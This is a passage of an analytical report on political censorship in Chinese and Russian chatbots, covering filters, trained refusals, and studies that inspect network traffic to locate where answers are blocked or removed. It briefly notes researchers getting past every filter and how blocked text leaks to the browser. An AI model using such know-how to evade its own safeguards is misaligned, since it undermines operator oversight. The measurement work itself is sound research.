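The argument also assumes that a company will choose the combination of methods that gets it through inspection with the smallest total loss, counting engineers' time, users lost to rivals and the expected punishment for mistakes. Miller found that Weibo disobeyed some directives for fear of censoring more than Tencent did, which supports this assumption. China Digital Times' *Documents Show How Weibo Filters Sensitive News* also reports hints in the leaked logs of a struggle to satisfy the government while keeping users active. Chatbot companies have many rivals too, with 611 generative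 AI services registered with the regulator by November 2025, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

The assumption about cost is weaker than the one about liability. WeChat blocked harmless Party phrases around the 2017 congress, which looks more like panic than an attempt to limit costs. Explaining this by a rise in expected punishment would let the assumption fit any outcome, since a strict company could be said to fear the regulator and a lax one to fear its rivals. The assumption can be tested only where companies' incentives are known to differ. Government-run sites, whose staff could lose their jobs over one post, held more posts for review than private sites did, so a state-owned company's chatbot should block more than a private company's. Outsiders also don't know how strict inspections are. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative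 AI Safety Standards* says it is unclear how far companies will follow the standards as they rush to develop new models.

Finally, the methods differ in ways that matter to a company trying to keep costs down:

| Method | Speed of change | Reliability | Cost to quality | Visibility to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters around the model | Minutes for a keyword | High for listed words, low for paraphrases if the filter only matches words | Blocks harmless questions that share a word | High, because the user sees a stock refusal or a vanishing answer |
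| Training | Days to months | Handles paraphrases, but sometimes fails | Can spread to neighbouring subjects | High for a refusal, low for an official answer |
| Control of retrieval | Minutes for a list of sites | Low by itself, because the model can still use what it learned in training | Thin or outdated answers | Low, unless users check which sources are missing |

King and colleagues found in their 2014 experiment that human censors on the platforms corrected the mistakes of keyword filters, usually within a day or two. A chatbot user is waiting for an answer, so the company needs to replace the human censors with software, either a second model that judges meaning or a main model trained to handle the subject itself.

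Speed pushes the other way, towards simple filters. A leaked Sina notice, described in CPJ's *Challenged in China* (2013), told staff to delete "harmful" information within five minutes. (Weibo's deletions usually took longer than that, so either staff missed the target or the clock started when somebody noticed the post.) No company can retrain a model that fast. The share of a ban's life that a method covers is

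share covered = 1 − (time needed to make the change ÷ length of the ban)

or zero if the change takes longer than the ban lasts. WeChat blocked the names of some congress delegates for about two days, so a two-week training run would have finished long after the ban ended. For the 1989 protests the same delay hardly matters. To keep costs down, a company should therefore combine training on permanent subjects with filters for new ones, and restrict the web search, which could otherwise bring in banned material that neither method anticipated.

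### Seven predictions

1. Companies will put filters around their models as well as training them. Weibo never relied on one method: according to CPJ, it blocked some posts outright, sent others to an editor and kept others out of its search results. A chatbot company has the same need to cover for the failures of each method. The prediction is wrong if a hosted service treats sensitive questions just as its downloaded weights do, including questions on subjects that became sensitive that week.

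2. Companies will differ widely in what they block. The keyword lists of chat programs and games overlapped very little, even on subjects that the companies clearly wanted to control. Chatbots should differ more in the phrases they block than in the broad subjects, and shared test categories or filters from the same supplier could make them more alike. A useful yardstick is how often a chatbot disagrees with itself when a tester repeats a question. If two companies' chatbots disagree with each other no more often than that, the prediction fails.

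3. Sensitive names will trigger blocks whether the user praises or criticises the person. Keyword review on the platforms held loyal posts at least as often as hostile ones. Names made up only 6.57 percent of a random sample of 7,000 game keywords, according to Lantern, but a single name can match far more messages than a long phrase does. The 2014 experiment also provides some evidence against this prediction, because posts that criticised leaders by name usually survived once human censors had read them. A chatbot has no human to release a blocked question. If it answers flattering questions about a person but blocks hostile ones of the same form, or if names make no difference, the prediction is wrong.

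4. Companies will suppress questions about mobilisation, such as where a protest is taking place, more than plain criticism. On the platforms, censors removed posts about protests far more often than posts about policy. The effect was fairly narrow: King and colleagues found that censors left up posts about Tibet and Xinjiang when no protest was under way, and posts about protests abroad or solely online. Suppression was also incomplete. Qin, Strömberg and Wu, in *The Political Economy of Social Media in China*, found millions of posts about corruption allegations, protests and strikes among 13.2 billion Weibo posts from 2009 to 2013. Weibo could still have removed protest posts at a higher rate than other posts, but it plainly did not remove them all. The prediction fails if chatbots block criticism of the government as often as similarly worded questions about a current protest.

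5. Visible refusals will gradually give way to evasive or official answers. People who ran into obvious censorship often kept looking for the material, while those who didn't notice it mostly carried on as before. But a refusal is cheap and a convincing official answer takes training, so the change should take several versions of a model. To check, a researcher would have to put the same questions to each new version. The prediction is wrong if the share of refusals stays level, or if it falls because the chatbot has started giving the facts.

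6. State text will enter models through their training data, including models made abroad. The state has scripted newspaper articles and planted hundreds of millions of posts, while censors have removed some of the competing text. Chinese developers must also reject sources with too much illegal content, a test that Party newspapers should pass easily. Foreign developers have no such duty, so in their case the prediction depends entirely on state text being plentiful and easy to collect. It fails if state-coordinated media is rare in the Chinese part of large training collections, or if training a model on more of it leaves the answers unchanged.

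7. Chatbots that search the web will inherit the rules of the search engine. CPJ reported in 2013 that the website China Digital Times had collected almost 2,000 words that Weibo had banned from its search, at least temporarily, since April 2011. If a chatbot regularly cites pages that the search engine behind it hides from ordinary users, the prediction is wrong.

### How much credit each prediction deserves

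Some of these predictions would be easy for anyone who had read the rules and nothing else. A simple way to measure what the platform record adds is the ratio

P(result | rules and platform record) ÷ P(result | rules alone)

If the rules alone make a result 95 percent likely, the ratio can't exceed 1/0.95, or about 1.05, so a success is worth almost nothing. If the rules alone make it 40 percent likely and the platform record raises that to 80 percent, the ratio is 2. Nobody can work out these probabilities exactly, but a rough ranking is possible:

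| Prediction | What the rules already lead one to expect | Credit if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Filters accompany training | The 2025 standard requires checks on questions and a 90 percent pass rate for raw answers | Almost none |
| Companies differ | Companies write their own lists, but share risk categories and pass marks | Moderate |
| Names trigger blocks whatever the stance | The standard expects keyword libraries, but its limit on needless refusals discourages crude ones | Moderate |
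| Mobilisation matters more than criticism | The bans cover both and do not rank them | High |
| Refusals give way to official answers | The limit on refusals already favours official answers | Little |
| State text enters models | The limits on sources favour official text in Chinese models and do not bind foreign developers | Little for Chinese models, high for foreign ones |
| Search rules carry over | The standard has no clause on retrieval, but companies are liable for what they repeat | Moderate |

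The prediction about filters would deserve more credit if it specified that a hosted chatbot will begin to block a newly sensitive subject within days, before the company releases a new model. No rule requires companies to block subjects that quickly.

### Where chatbots are unlike platforms

A chatbot company is responsible for what its own product says rather than for other people's posts, so it will probably be more cautious than platforms were. It can also train its model to give the approved version in the first place. Weibo could delete a user's complaint or bury it under cheerful posts, but it could not rewrite the complaint as praise. This difference strengthens the case for expecting chatbots to give official answers.

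The prediction about mobilisation is the weakest when applied to chatbots, because a chatbot's answer does not reach a crowd. But TOM-Skype, Sina UC and WeChat also censored private chats, so they are probably a better guide to chatbots than Weibo is. A chatbot can also tell thousands of people about the same protest, one at a time, and any of them can post a screenshot. Even so, the difference in censorship between protest questions and criticism may be much smaller for chatbots than it was for posts.

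A post stays the same after its author submits it, but a chatbot may answer a question acceptably 20 times and then write something forbidden. Yu makes a similar point about the unpredictability of generated text. Suppose a trained model gives a forbidden answer once in 1,000 attempts. If n people ask the question, the chance that at least one of them gets such an answer is

1 − 0.999^n

For 1,000 people the chance is 63 percent, and for 10,000 it is more than 99.9 percent. A company with millions of users can't rely on training alone if a single bad answer could get it into trouble. This is a stronger reason to expect filters than anything in the platform record.

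The platforms have no counterpart to open weights, which users can download and run without the company's filters. The predictions about filters and search therefore apply only to the hosted service, and the prediction about names applies mostly to it. The others could also apply to downloaded weights, though companies should differ less there because the weights don't include their separate keyword lists. A company that wants foreign users might keep political training light and rely on filters in China, but the Chinese standard tests the model's raw answers, which limits this strategy.

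### Trying the forecast on Russia

The forecast should also apply to another state if companies there face real consequences for what their chatbots write, can choose their own methods, and lose users when the answers get worse. The predictions about training data and search also require plenty of state text in the local language and search engines that already censor. If officials ran the chatbots themselves, the argument about cost would mostly fail.

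Russia only partly meets these conditions. *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) explains that Russian developers were subject to content rules for years, but those rules largely did not cover AI. A law on large models, which took effect on 1 September 2026, offers state support to models that qualify as "sovereign" or "national", provided they conform to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". An industry source quoted in Meduza's *Russia's State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026) expected the model from Sber, a state-controlled bank, to qualify as sovereign and the model from Yandex, the search company, to qualify as national.

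*Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) reports that from March 2027 the Russian government may reserve some uses for the two approved kinds of model, though the law does not ban others. Under this law, a Russian company mainly risks losing privileges, while a Chinese company risks losing permission to operate. Informal pressure may matter more, since government-approved investors now own Yandex and the leading developers all depend on the state for licences and contracts. These developers also face foreign competition. *Certain topics are temporarily restricted* (Meduza, 2025) reports that Russians prefer foreign chatbots.

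The best evidence on how Russian companies block answers predates the law. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to "tell me about" each of 2,371 political figures, in each of the UN's six official languages that the model supported. They looked for identical refusals to questions about different people, which suggest that a filter had replaced the model's own answer. Yandex's YandexGPT and Sber's GigaChat both gave such refusals. Both refused especially often in Russian, and most often about people born in Russia.

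These results fit the prediction that companies use filters, though a model can also learn a stock sentence in training. They fit the prediction about names less conclusively, because Noels and colleagues did not compare praise with criticism. Still, the questions were neutral, so a name seems to have been enough to cause a refusal. YandexGPT created a small amount of friction when it answered a question in Russian about Hunter Biden by saying that many websites had information on the topic and linking to Yandex's search engine.

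In *iva's shortform*, a LessWrong user put 21 politically sensitive questions to the downloaded open weights of GigaChat 3. In Russian, the model refused three and gave pro-Russian answers to three others. If this is typical, Sber did little political training and left most of the control to filters. Russia had no equivalent of China's 90 percent requirement for raw answers, so filters alone would have been the cheapest choice. However, the test was small, another AI model judged the answers, and both the questions and the GigaChat version differed from those in the earlier test by Noels and colleagues.

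Complaints from Russian officials might also lead companies to replace refusals with official answers. *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (The Moscow Times, 2024) reports that Valery Fadeyev, head of the presidential Human Rights Council, complained in 2024 that chatbots from Yandex and the social network VKontakte would not discuss the massacre of civilians in Bucha, Ukraine. Another council member, Igor Ashmanov, argued that a child asking about Bucha "should have one answer", as Nordot reported. But there is little sign that companies complied. A later article in the Lithuanian newspaper Respublica described Yandex's assistant Alice still replacing an answer with a stock refusal.

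Russian chatbots may also give answers that Alibaba trained into its Qwen models to satisfy Chinese regulators, a problem that the Chinese platform record could not have suggested. Kuteynikov and Popovets report that Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro using Qwen weights, and that the bank T-Bank and the telecoms company MTS also built models on Qwen. A tester who finds such a chatbot evasive about Tiananmen should check whether the original Qwen model is evasive too before looking for a Russian motive.

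A proposed Russian government scheme would allow a further test of the forecast. Developers would disclose their filters, and accredited laboratories would question each model and try to get round its safeguards. The government had not adopted the scheme by early October 2026. If it does adopt it, a company whose filters are easy to evade will have a reason to also train the model itself to give official answers. Later GigaChat weights should then give such answers more often than GigaChat 3 did.

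## Testing a live chatbot for blocking

The first three predictions were that companies would put filters around their models, differ widely in what they block, and block sensitive names whether the user praises or criticises the person. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues tested five Chinese chatbots for such blocking in March 2025 and presented the results in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They used the companies' ordinary websites and recorded both what appeared on the screen and what the companies' servers sent to the browser.

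### What the server sent and what the screen showed

One of their questions to Qwen, Alibaba's chatbot, was "Who is the leader of China?" The screen showed a warning that "output text data may contain inappropriate content!" But the server had already sent the browser a complete answer, which named Xi Jinping and mentioned the influence that comes with his position in the Communist Party. The model had answered correctly and politely, and a filter had then removed the answer.

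Qwen's warning is at least a hint of a filter, but when DeepSeek blocks a question at the input stage, the screen shows only a polite sentence that looks just like a trained refusal. A tester has to inspect the network traffic to tell a block from a refusal. That traffic is encrypted, but the researchers could decrypt their own because they controlled the browser. Chatbots send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it, so the traffic also shows, in order, whether a search began, which results came back and how much of an answer followed.

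Ablove and colleagues worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to write 80 questions that seemed likely to trigger censorship. They put each question into English, simplified Chinese (the mainland's script) and traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan and Hong Kong), which made 240 queries. A program sent every query five times to each of five services: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Qwen, ByteDance's Doubao, and Kimi, from the start-up Moonshot. Each time, it opened a new conversation with web search switched on, typed the query letter by letter with realistic pauses, and saved the text on the screen. It ran the full set at most once a day on each service.

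### Locating a block

The missing stages show where a block occurred. For example, if the server sends search results but no answer, something stopped the process between the two.

| Where the block falls | What the server sends | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Input | An error or stock sentence, with no search and no answer | A refusal or warning |
| During the search (Baidu-Chat only) | Search terms, but no results | A refusal |
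| After the search (post-search block) | Search results, then an error or a stock sentence | A refusal |
| Output | Part or all of a real answer, usually followed by an error | An answer that vanishes or breaks off |
| No block, but the model itself refuses | A refusal in small pieces, with a normal ending | A refusal |

Three of the services make this easy by sending error codes. Qwen's code is "data-inspection-failed", and a separate field shows whether the stage was input or output. DeepSeek and Kimi send codes containing the words "content-filter", and the researchers worked out the stage from when the code arrived.

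Doubao and Baidu-Chat send no such codes. When Doubao blocks, it shows a fixed sentence ("Sorry, I can't answer your question") and a pop-up suggesting another subject. When Baidu-Chat blocks an output, its server sends the whole answer, but the page displays only part of it, sometimes just a word or two. Ablove and colleagues considered whether a slow browser might have caused this, and rejected that explanation because the answers to some questions were cut off in run after run. This is good evidence against a slow browser for those questions, but weaker for questions whose answers were cut off only once or twice.

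Vanishing text is the only trace of blocking that can be seen without special equipment. In early 2025 the German broadcaster DW watched DeepSeek write an answer about Taiwan's status and delete it seconds later. In Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI*, a test of three chatbots later that year, DeepSeek was listing China's Nobel laureates when the whole list disappeared just as "Liu…" appeared. The name was presumably Liu Xiaobo, the human rights campaigner who won the peace prize in 2010. Liu is a very common surname, so the filter was probably responding to text that had not yet reached the screen.

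### How much each service blocked

The services differed enormously. Baidu-Chat blocked 186 of the 240 queries at least once, and Doubao blocked 14.

| Service | Queries blocked at least once | Blocks in all five runs | Before the answer began | During the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | 504 | 108 | 396 |
| Kimi | 117 | 384 | 181 | 203 |
| DeepSeek | 88 | 230 | 87 | 143 |
| Qwen | 62 | 223 | 165 | 58 |
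| Doubao | 14 | 62 | 55 | 7 |

(Some of the numbers in the last three columns are worked out from percentages in the article.)

The second column counts a query as blocked if even one of its five attempts failed. The third column gives the share of all attempts that failed, which matters more to someone who asks a question only once. That share was 42 percent for Baidu-Chat (504 of 1,200), 32 percent for Kimi and 5 percent for Doubao. DeepSeek and Qwen were almost level at about 19 percent each, although DeepSeek blocked many more queries at least once.

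The reason is that Qwen mostly blocked at the input stage, where it was completely consistent. Its 165 input blocks came from 33 queries, each blocked in all five runs. Kimi, DeepSeek and Doubao also repeated their input blocks in every run. A filter that checks the question should behave this way, because the question is the same each time.

Output blocks depend on what the model writes, which can vary from run to run. In 349 cases, a service blocked a query at the output stage at least once, but it did so in all five runs in only 29 of them. "Who is the leader of China?" was one of the more reliable triggers, since almost any correct answer contains Xi's name. DeepSeek blocked its answer to that question in at least four of the five runs in each language. Baidu-Chat was similarly consistent when asked about the sources of tension between the United States and China, a question that tends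 to produce an answer about the South China Sea.

A tester who asks each question once will therefore miss many output blocks. If a service blocks a question with probability q on each attempt, the chance of seeing no block in n attempts is

(1 − q)^n

If q is 30 percent, one attempt misses the block 70 percent of the time, five attempts all miss it 17 percent of the time, and ten all miss it 3 percent.

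The article contains two errors. It describes DeepSeek's 143 blocks as input blocks, but they make up 62.2 percent of the service's total, the share it gives elsewhere for output blocks. Its per-service counts of the 29 consistent output blocks also add up to 32. Neither error changes the general findings, and the researchers have published their raw data, so anyone can recount.

The language of a question affected blocking more than one would expect if the filters understood meaning. DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao each blocked the same questions at input in both Chinese scripts, but a largely different set in English. Qwen blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty at input in English, yet usually answered both in Chinese. The most likely explanation is that the companies keep separate keyword lists for each language. The article names only two questions that Qwen, DeepSeek,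 Doubao and Kimi all blocked at input in both scripts: what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, and what "May 35th" means. The researchers also got past the filters for every question that a service had blocked at the input or output stage.

### Blocks at the search stage

Most of the platforms in the older studies had no equivalent of a post-search block, because they did not fetch outside material before showing a user's post. Kimi had the most post-search blocks, with 121 on 30 queries, or about four in five runs. Its server sent the search results, then an instruction to remove them, then the filter error. Baidu-Chat had 69 post-search blocks on 28 queries. It also stopped 38 attempts after announcing its search terms but before sending any results. This second kind of block works much like an input filter, because Baidu-Chat uses the question as a search term. Baidu-Chat had only one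 ordinary input block in the study. DeepSeek had a few post-search blocks, while Qwen and Doubao had none.

Whether searching makes a block more likely is less clear. Of the questions not blocked at input, DeepSeek answered 22 percent when it had searched and 88 percent when it had not. Kimi answered 67 and 91 percent, while Qwen answered more often after a search, at 95 percent compared with 80. But the services control when a search is run, and they may search more often for the kind of current political question that filters catch. To separate the effect of searching from the effect of the question, a tester would have to ask the same questions with search switched on and off at random.

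A forbidden website in the results did not always lead to a block either. Ablove and colleagues listed the ten sites that each service returned most often, 33 in all, and found that the Great Firewall blocks seven of them, including Wikipedia and the *New York Times*. When Wikipedia was among the results, Qwen still answered 339 times out of 373 and Kimi 157 times out of 264. DeepSeek answered only five times out of 33, but 27 of its 28 blocks came during the answer, which suggests that the model's text triggered the filter, rather than the source of the information.

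### Censored text on the user's machine

Both kinds of late block leave censored material in the browser. A post-search block comes after the links have arrived, and Kimi returned an average of 27 links per query. Slides by Ablove and colleagues trace a request for information about mass surveillance in China. The server first sent links to pages from Wikipedia and Human Rights Watch, then an answer covering the state's monitoring systems, surveillance in Xinjiang and cameras in the cities, and finally the error that removed the answer from the screen. In DeepSeek and Qwen, the blocked answers were on average nearly as long as the complete ones, while Kimi tended to cut its answers off earlier.

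The hidden text also shows what the filter blocked, which is rarely visible, and some of it was mild. Asked about the Cultural Revolution, Baidu-Chat showed one sentence on how Mao Zedong had transformed Chinese society. The page hid the rest of the answer, which made similar points about modernisation and Marxist education, with one remark about the Party becoming more authoritarian.

Ablove and colleagues warn that these leaks may not last. A company could end them by checking each answer before sending it. If the leaks stop, a tester will see fewer output blocks in the traffic, but that won't mean the service is censoring less.

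### What one week in March 2025 can support

The counts cover 9 to 16 March 2025 and early models such as DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-1.0 and Qwen-2.5 Max. All five services had changed in some way since January. Baidu-Chat, for instance, began to offer DeepSeek's models alongside its own, so it is unclear whose models a later test of Baidu-Chat would be testing.

The choice of questions limits the results more. Experts picked them to trigger censorship, so the figure of 186 out of 240 can't be used to estimate how often Baidu-Chat blocks ordinary questions. The study also had no matched control questions, so it can't show how much harmless material the filters catch. Each question started a new conversation, so the results don't cover filters that react to several messages together.

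The researchers worked from the United States. In February 2025 they had run smaller tests over public networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan and seen the same kinds of blocks. WeChat, by contrast, applied its chat keywords only to accounts registered with mainland Chinese phone numbers. Qwen's main connection was to an address in the United States, which weakens the rule of thumb that servers abroad don't run live checks. However, an address identifies only the first computer that receives the question, and that computer may pass it on to another country. None of the tests took place in mainland China, where the services may well be stricter.

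### Why a financial question gets refused

A benchmark unrelated to censorship supplies some of the missing control questions. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) tested 20 models, eight of them from Chinese companies, on 495 annual reports from around the world. For each report, the models received five passages and the same six questions, such as what the company's total revenue was. If a Chinese model gives the revenue of hundreds of companies but refuses to give it for one, the question itself can't be the reason for the refusal.

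Three DeepSeek models returned the error "Content Exists Risk" for the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned liquor company. Moutai's annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. The answers would have been about revenue and business segments, so the passages sent with the questions presumably triggered the filter. Spörer did not report removing the speech and asking again, which would have shown whether the speech was the cause. Two of the three DeepSeek runs used the same undated model name, so they may have reached the same model.

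Moonshot's own programming interface refused 20 questions sent to Kimi K2.6. Eight were about Moutai and four about Industrial Bank, both Chinese state-owned companies. Two were about the American fashion company Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions business disruption from protests in Hong Kong. The other six were about Nintendo, and nothing in its report seems political. No model from outside China refused any questions.

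Spörer then sent the same 20 questions to Kimi K2.6 through NanoGPT, a reseller that passes requests on to other companies' models, and got answers to all of them. Whether a question is refused therefore depends on both the model and the route used to reach it. Kimi K2.6 refused questions about Moutai when served through Moonshot's interface at the time, but it would be wrong to say that the model itself refuses them.

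The access route also affects the published refusal rate. The final results for the eight Chinese models include 18 refusals in 23,736 attempts, or 0.08 percent. They exclude Kimi's 20 refusals through Moonshot's own interface, because the benchmark kept the answers that came through NanoGPT instead. Moonshot's interface handled roughly 2,600 questions, so its refusal rate was nearly 0.8 percent, ten times the published average. The three models with no refusals, from Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu, were tested only through resellers.

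But using a reseller does not always avoid the filter. Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) reached all the models in *InfoOps Bench* through another reseller, OpenRouter. They asked for social media posts on 50 factual claims critical of China, each worded in four ways. Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of the 200 requests to Kimi K3 before the model could respond. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also used OpenRouter and got errors from Alibaba's Qwen3-Max on sensitive questions about Taiwan, although the model answered every financial question sent the same way. So if a test through a reseller meets no blocking, the reseller may avoid the filter, or the test may have contained nothing that would trigger it.

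A chatbot can also behave differently on its website than through its programming interface. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared the two for seven models from three providers, and noted that a matching model name does not guarantee the same version. A usable record of a refusal therefore needs the model's name and version, the company that ran it, the website or interface, the date, and the exact error message.

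### Newer tests

The later tests are narrower than the NDSS study, and most use programming interfaces instead of websites, but they show that the filters still exist. Potash (2026), in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, ran into them while testing a guessing game in which a model reads up to 1,024 opening paragraphs from Wikipedia. Two Chinese companies' interfaces rejected the longest prompts without giving a reason. To find the cause, Potash repeatedly halved the text, much as researchers had done with WeChat's keywords.

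Moonshot's filter rejected three of the 1,024 paragraphs. They were about a class of Taiwanese frigates, an intellectual purged under Mao, and Simon Cheng, a Hong Kong activist whom the Chinese authorities detained in 2019. Zhipu's filter also rejected the paragraph about Cheng. Potash stopped searching there, so the test doesn't show whether Zhipu's filter would have rejected the other two.

The paragraph about Cheng mentions an accusation of "soliciting prostitutes", which might have set off a filter for sexual content. When Potash deleted the sentence containing those words, the paragraph was no longer blocked. But the same sentence also described Cheng's detention, so the test shows which sentence triggered the block but not why. Deleting the two parts separately would have been a better test.

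Three paragraphs in 1,024 is not many, but the risk grows with the length of the prompt. If paragraphs like these turn up at random, the chance that a prompt of n paragraphs contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 3/1,024)^n

This is about 25 percent for 100 paragraphs and 95 percent for 1,000. Anyone who gives a Chinese service long documents to summarise is likely to trigger the filter eventually, whatever the documents are for.

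Potash also found that Moonshot's filter was not perfectly consistent. It rejected one prompt ten times in a row after letting it through twice. Potash therefore counted a prompt as blocked after one rejection, but as allowed only after three passes in a row. If a forbidden prompt gets through one time in six, it will get through three times in a row only about once in 216 tries. The input filters of March 2025 looked fully consistent over five runs, but so few runs could easily have missed an occasional lapse.

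Alibaba's filter is still active as well. According to *SeekerGym* (2026), which tests how well models gather information, Alibaba's cloud service blocked every step of the work on the Wikipedia articles about the former leaders Jiang Zemin, Hu Yaobang and Li Peng. Almost 98 percent of its blocks involved Chinese history. Several Qwen models on Alibaba's interface returned too many errors for *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) to use the results, but it was able to test a downloaded Qwen model.

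None of these tests tracks one service over time. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can. It regularly asks DeepSeek and two OpenAI models to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 subjects, 20 of them chosen because they are heavily censored on the Chinese web. The passages stay the same, so a change in the refusal rate must come from the service or from chance. In the summer of 2025, the system detected changes in OpenAI's models that the company had not announced. It does not by itself distinguish filters from trained refusals, but recording the error codes would help considerably.

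### The first three predictions

The prediction that companies would use filters as well as training was correct. All five services in the NDSS study had filters, and the traffic shows the filters removing answers that the models had already generated. The prediction deserves almost no credit, because the rules alone made this outcome nearly certain.

A stricter version of the prediction was that chatbots would start blocking a newly sensitive subject within days. In early August 2025, police in the city of Jiangyou beat people protesting the official response to a bullying case. That month the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, typed "Jiangyou police" into several chatbots. Kimi and Zhipu's chatbot refused immediately. DeepSeek began an answer about the protests and then removed it, although the version in use dated from May, before the protests. When asked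 about police beating people there, Baidu's Ernie gave what looked like a prepared statement calling the claim inaccurate.

Training in May could not have covered a protest in August, so a filter is by far the most likely cause of DeepSeek's deletion. But it may have been an old filter that catches any answer about police and protesters. The China Media Project did not report asking about the police in another city, or about Jiangyou before the protests. Either test would have helped to show that the companies had added something new. The faster version of the prediction is probably right, but the evidence for it is a handful of questions about one event.

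The evidence for large differences between companies is much stronger. The test was whether two companies' chatbots differ from each other more often than each one's outcomes differ when a question is repeated. Baidu-Chat blocked 42 percent of attempts and Doubao 5 percent, so if each gets the same question once, the outcomes must differ at least 37 percent of the time. Doubao's outcomes hardly ever differed between repeats. Judging by its totals, Baidu-Chat's differed just under half the time at most, so the average for the two is no more than about a quarter. The prediction therefore holds for this pair, provided that Baidu-Chat's cut-off answers really were blocks. It also fits the responses about Jiangyou, where Doubao described the bullying case and merely suggested a change of subject. DeepSeek and Qwen blocked such similar shares of attempts that testing the prediction for them would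 require a query-by-query comparison.

The evidence that names trigger blocking is suggestive but incomplete. Filters blocked a neutral statement that Xi leads China, financial questions accompanied by a respectful quotation from Xi, and a mostly favourable account of Mao, so text clearly does not have to be critical to be blocked. It is less clear that the names were responsible. Jiang, Hu and Li were all closely connected with the events of 1989, and mentions of those events in their Wikipedia articles could have triggered a filter.

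None of these studies compared praise and criticism of the same person. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) varied whether a request supported or opposed the government, but it studied political activity and could not separate the effects of filters from those of training. A direct test would put one name into flattering, neutral and hostile questions of the same form, and send each question many times by a single route. It would also need the same questions about someone the state has no reason to protect.

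## Testing for refusals and official answers trained into the model

Network traffic can reveal a filter, but it looks normal when the model itself writes a refusal or repeats the government's position. To find control that a company has trained into its model, testers compare Chinese models with foreign ones, compare a model's reasoning with its final answer, or run a downloaded copy without the company's filters.

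### Chinese and foreign models compared

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. The four Chinese models were 2023 versions of BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Ernie Bot and a 2025 version of DeepSeek. The five American models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 2. Every question began "Please tell me about". The subjects came from King, Pan and Roberts's work on censored events, Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and a list of Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually before blocking the whole Chinese edition in 2015.

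In each conversation, a model received all 145 questions in random order, and most models went through 100 conversations. A reply counted as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". A reply counted as completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts. For example, an answer about Gao Yu had to state that Gao is a journalist and that the authorities had arrested her.

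The table shows results for questions in Chinese. Lengths are in characters and leave out refusals. Where Pan and Xu ran a model at several settings, the figures are averages.

| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate | Length, 30 less-sensitive questions | Length, all 145 questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% | 422 | 337 | −20% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 22% | 591 | 406 | −31% |
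| Ernie Bot | 32% | 18% | 322 | 247 | −23% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 9% | 457 | 447 | −2% |
| GPT-4 | 2% | 10% | 415 | 386 | −7% |
| Llama 2 | 1% | – | 322 | 318 | −1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 7% | 546 | 516 | −5% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 8% | 1,114 | 982 | −12% |

The gap in refusals is large and consistent, but the accuracy results are more mixed. Only DeepSeek and Ernie Bot did clearly worse than the American models. BaiChuan may look accurate only because it refused so often. If the 8 percent of its answers counted as completely wrong is a share of all questions, the rate among the questions it answered was about 21 percent. Some wrong answers disputed the question, some left out the sensitive part, and others were made up. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

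Pan and Xu also report that the Chinese models wrote shorter answers, even with refusals excluded. Most of that gap comes from GPT-4o, whose answers were unusually long. The four Chinese models averaged 359 characters and the five American ones 506, but without GPT-4o the American average falls to 387. A comparison within each model is more informative. DeepSeek's answers were 31 percent shorter over the full set than on the less-sensitive questions, while no American model's answers shrank by more than 12 percent. So DeepSeek, BaiChuan and Ernie Bot seem to have written less about sensitive subjects even when they answered.

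### Could censored training text explain the gap?

Chinese models might refuse more because they are weaker, because Chinese customers want something different, because the models learned from censored text, or because companies trained them to refuse. Pan and Xu used two comparisons to separate these explanations.

The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on the 30 less-sensitive questions, which covered subjects such as the Charity Law, the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and Xi Jinping. This is good evidence against a general weakness or a difference in taste. But Pan and Xu had checked that Baidu, a censored search engine, had information on each of these subjects, so approved Chinese text about them is plentiful. A model that had merely learned from censored text would therefore also do better on these questions.

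Pan and Xu also compared each model's refusals in Chinese and English. If censored Chinese text caused the refusals, a model should refuse more in Chinese. The models did, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models, so Pan and Xu conclude that training text cannot explain the whole gap.

This assumes that what a model learns in Chinese mostly stays in Chinese. Suppose Chinese text raises a model's refusal rate by d percentage points in Chinese, and a share t of the effect carries over into English. The difference between the two languages is then

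d × (1 − t)

If d is 30 and t is 0.8, the difference is only 6 points, although Chinese text caused all 30. Models use in one language what they have learned in another, so t could easily be this high. *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026) reports that in tests by SpeechMap, a public testing project, the open weights of Alibaba's Qwen3 censored criticism of China most thoroughly in Chinese, less thoroughly in English, and only sometimes in Finnish. That looks like partial carry-over, though Alibaba may simply have trained the model on English examples as well.

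Pan and Xu are probably still right about the refusals, but for a different reason. A model trained without text on a topic tends to guess rather than refuse. The apology they quote from ChatGLM, which mentions being "an AI assistant", is the kind of sentence a model learns from sample answers. Censored text remains a good explanation for the inaccurate answers.

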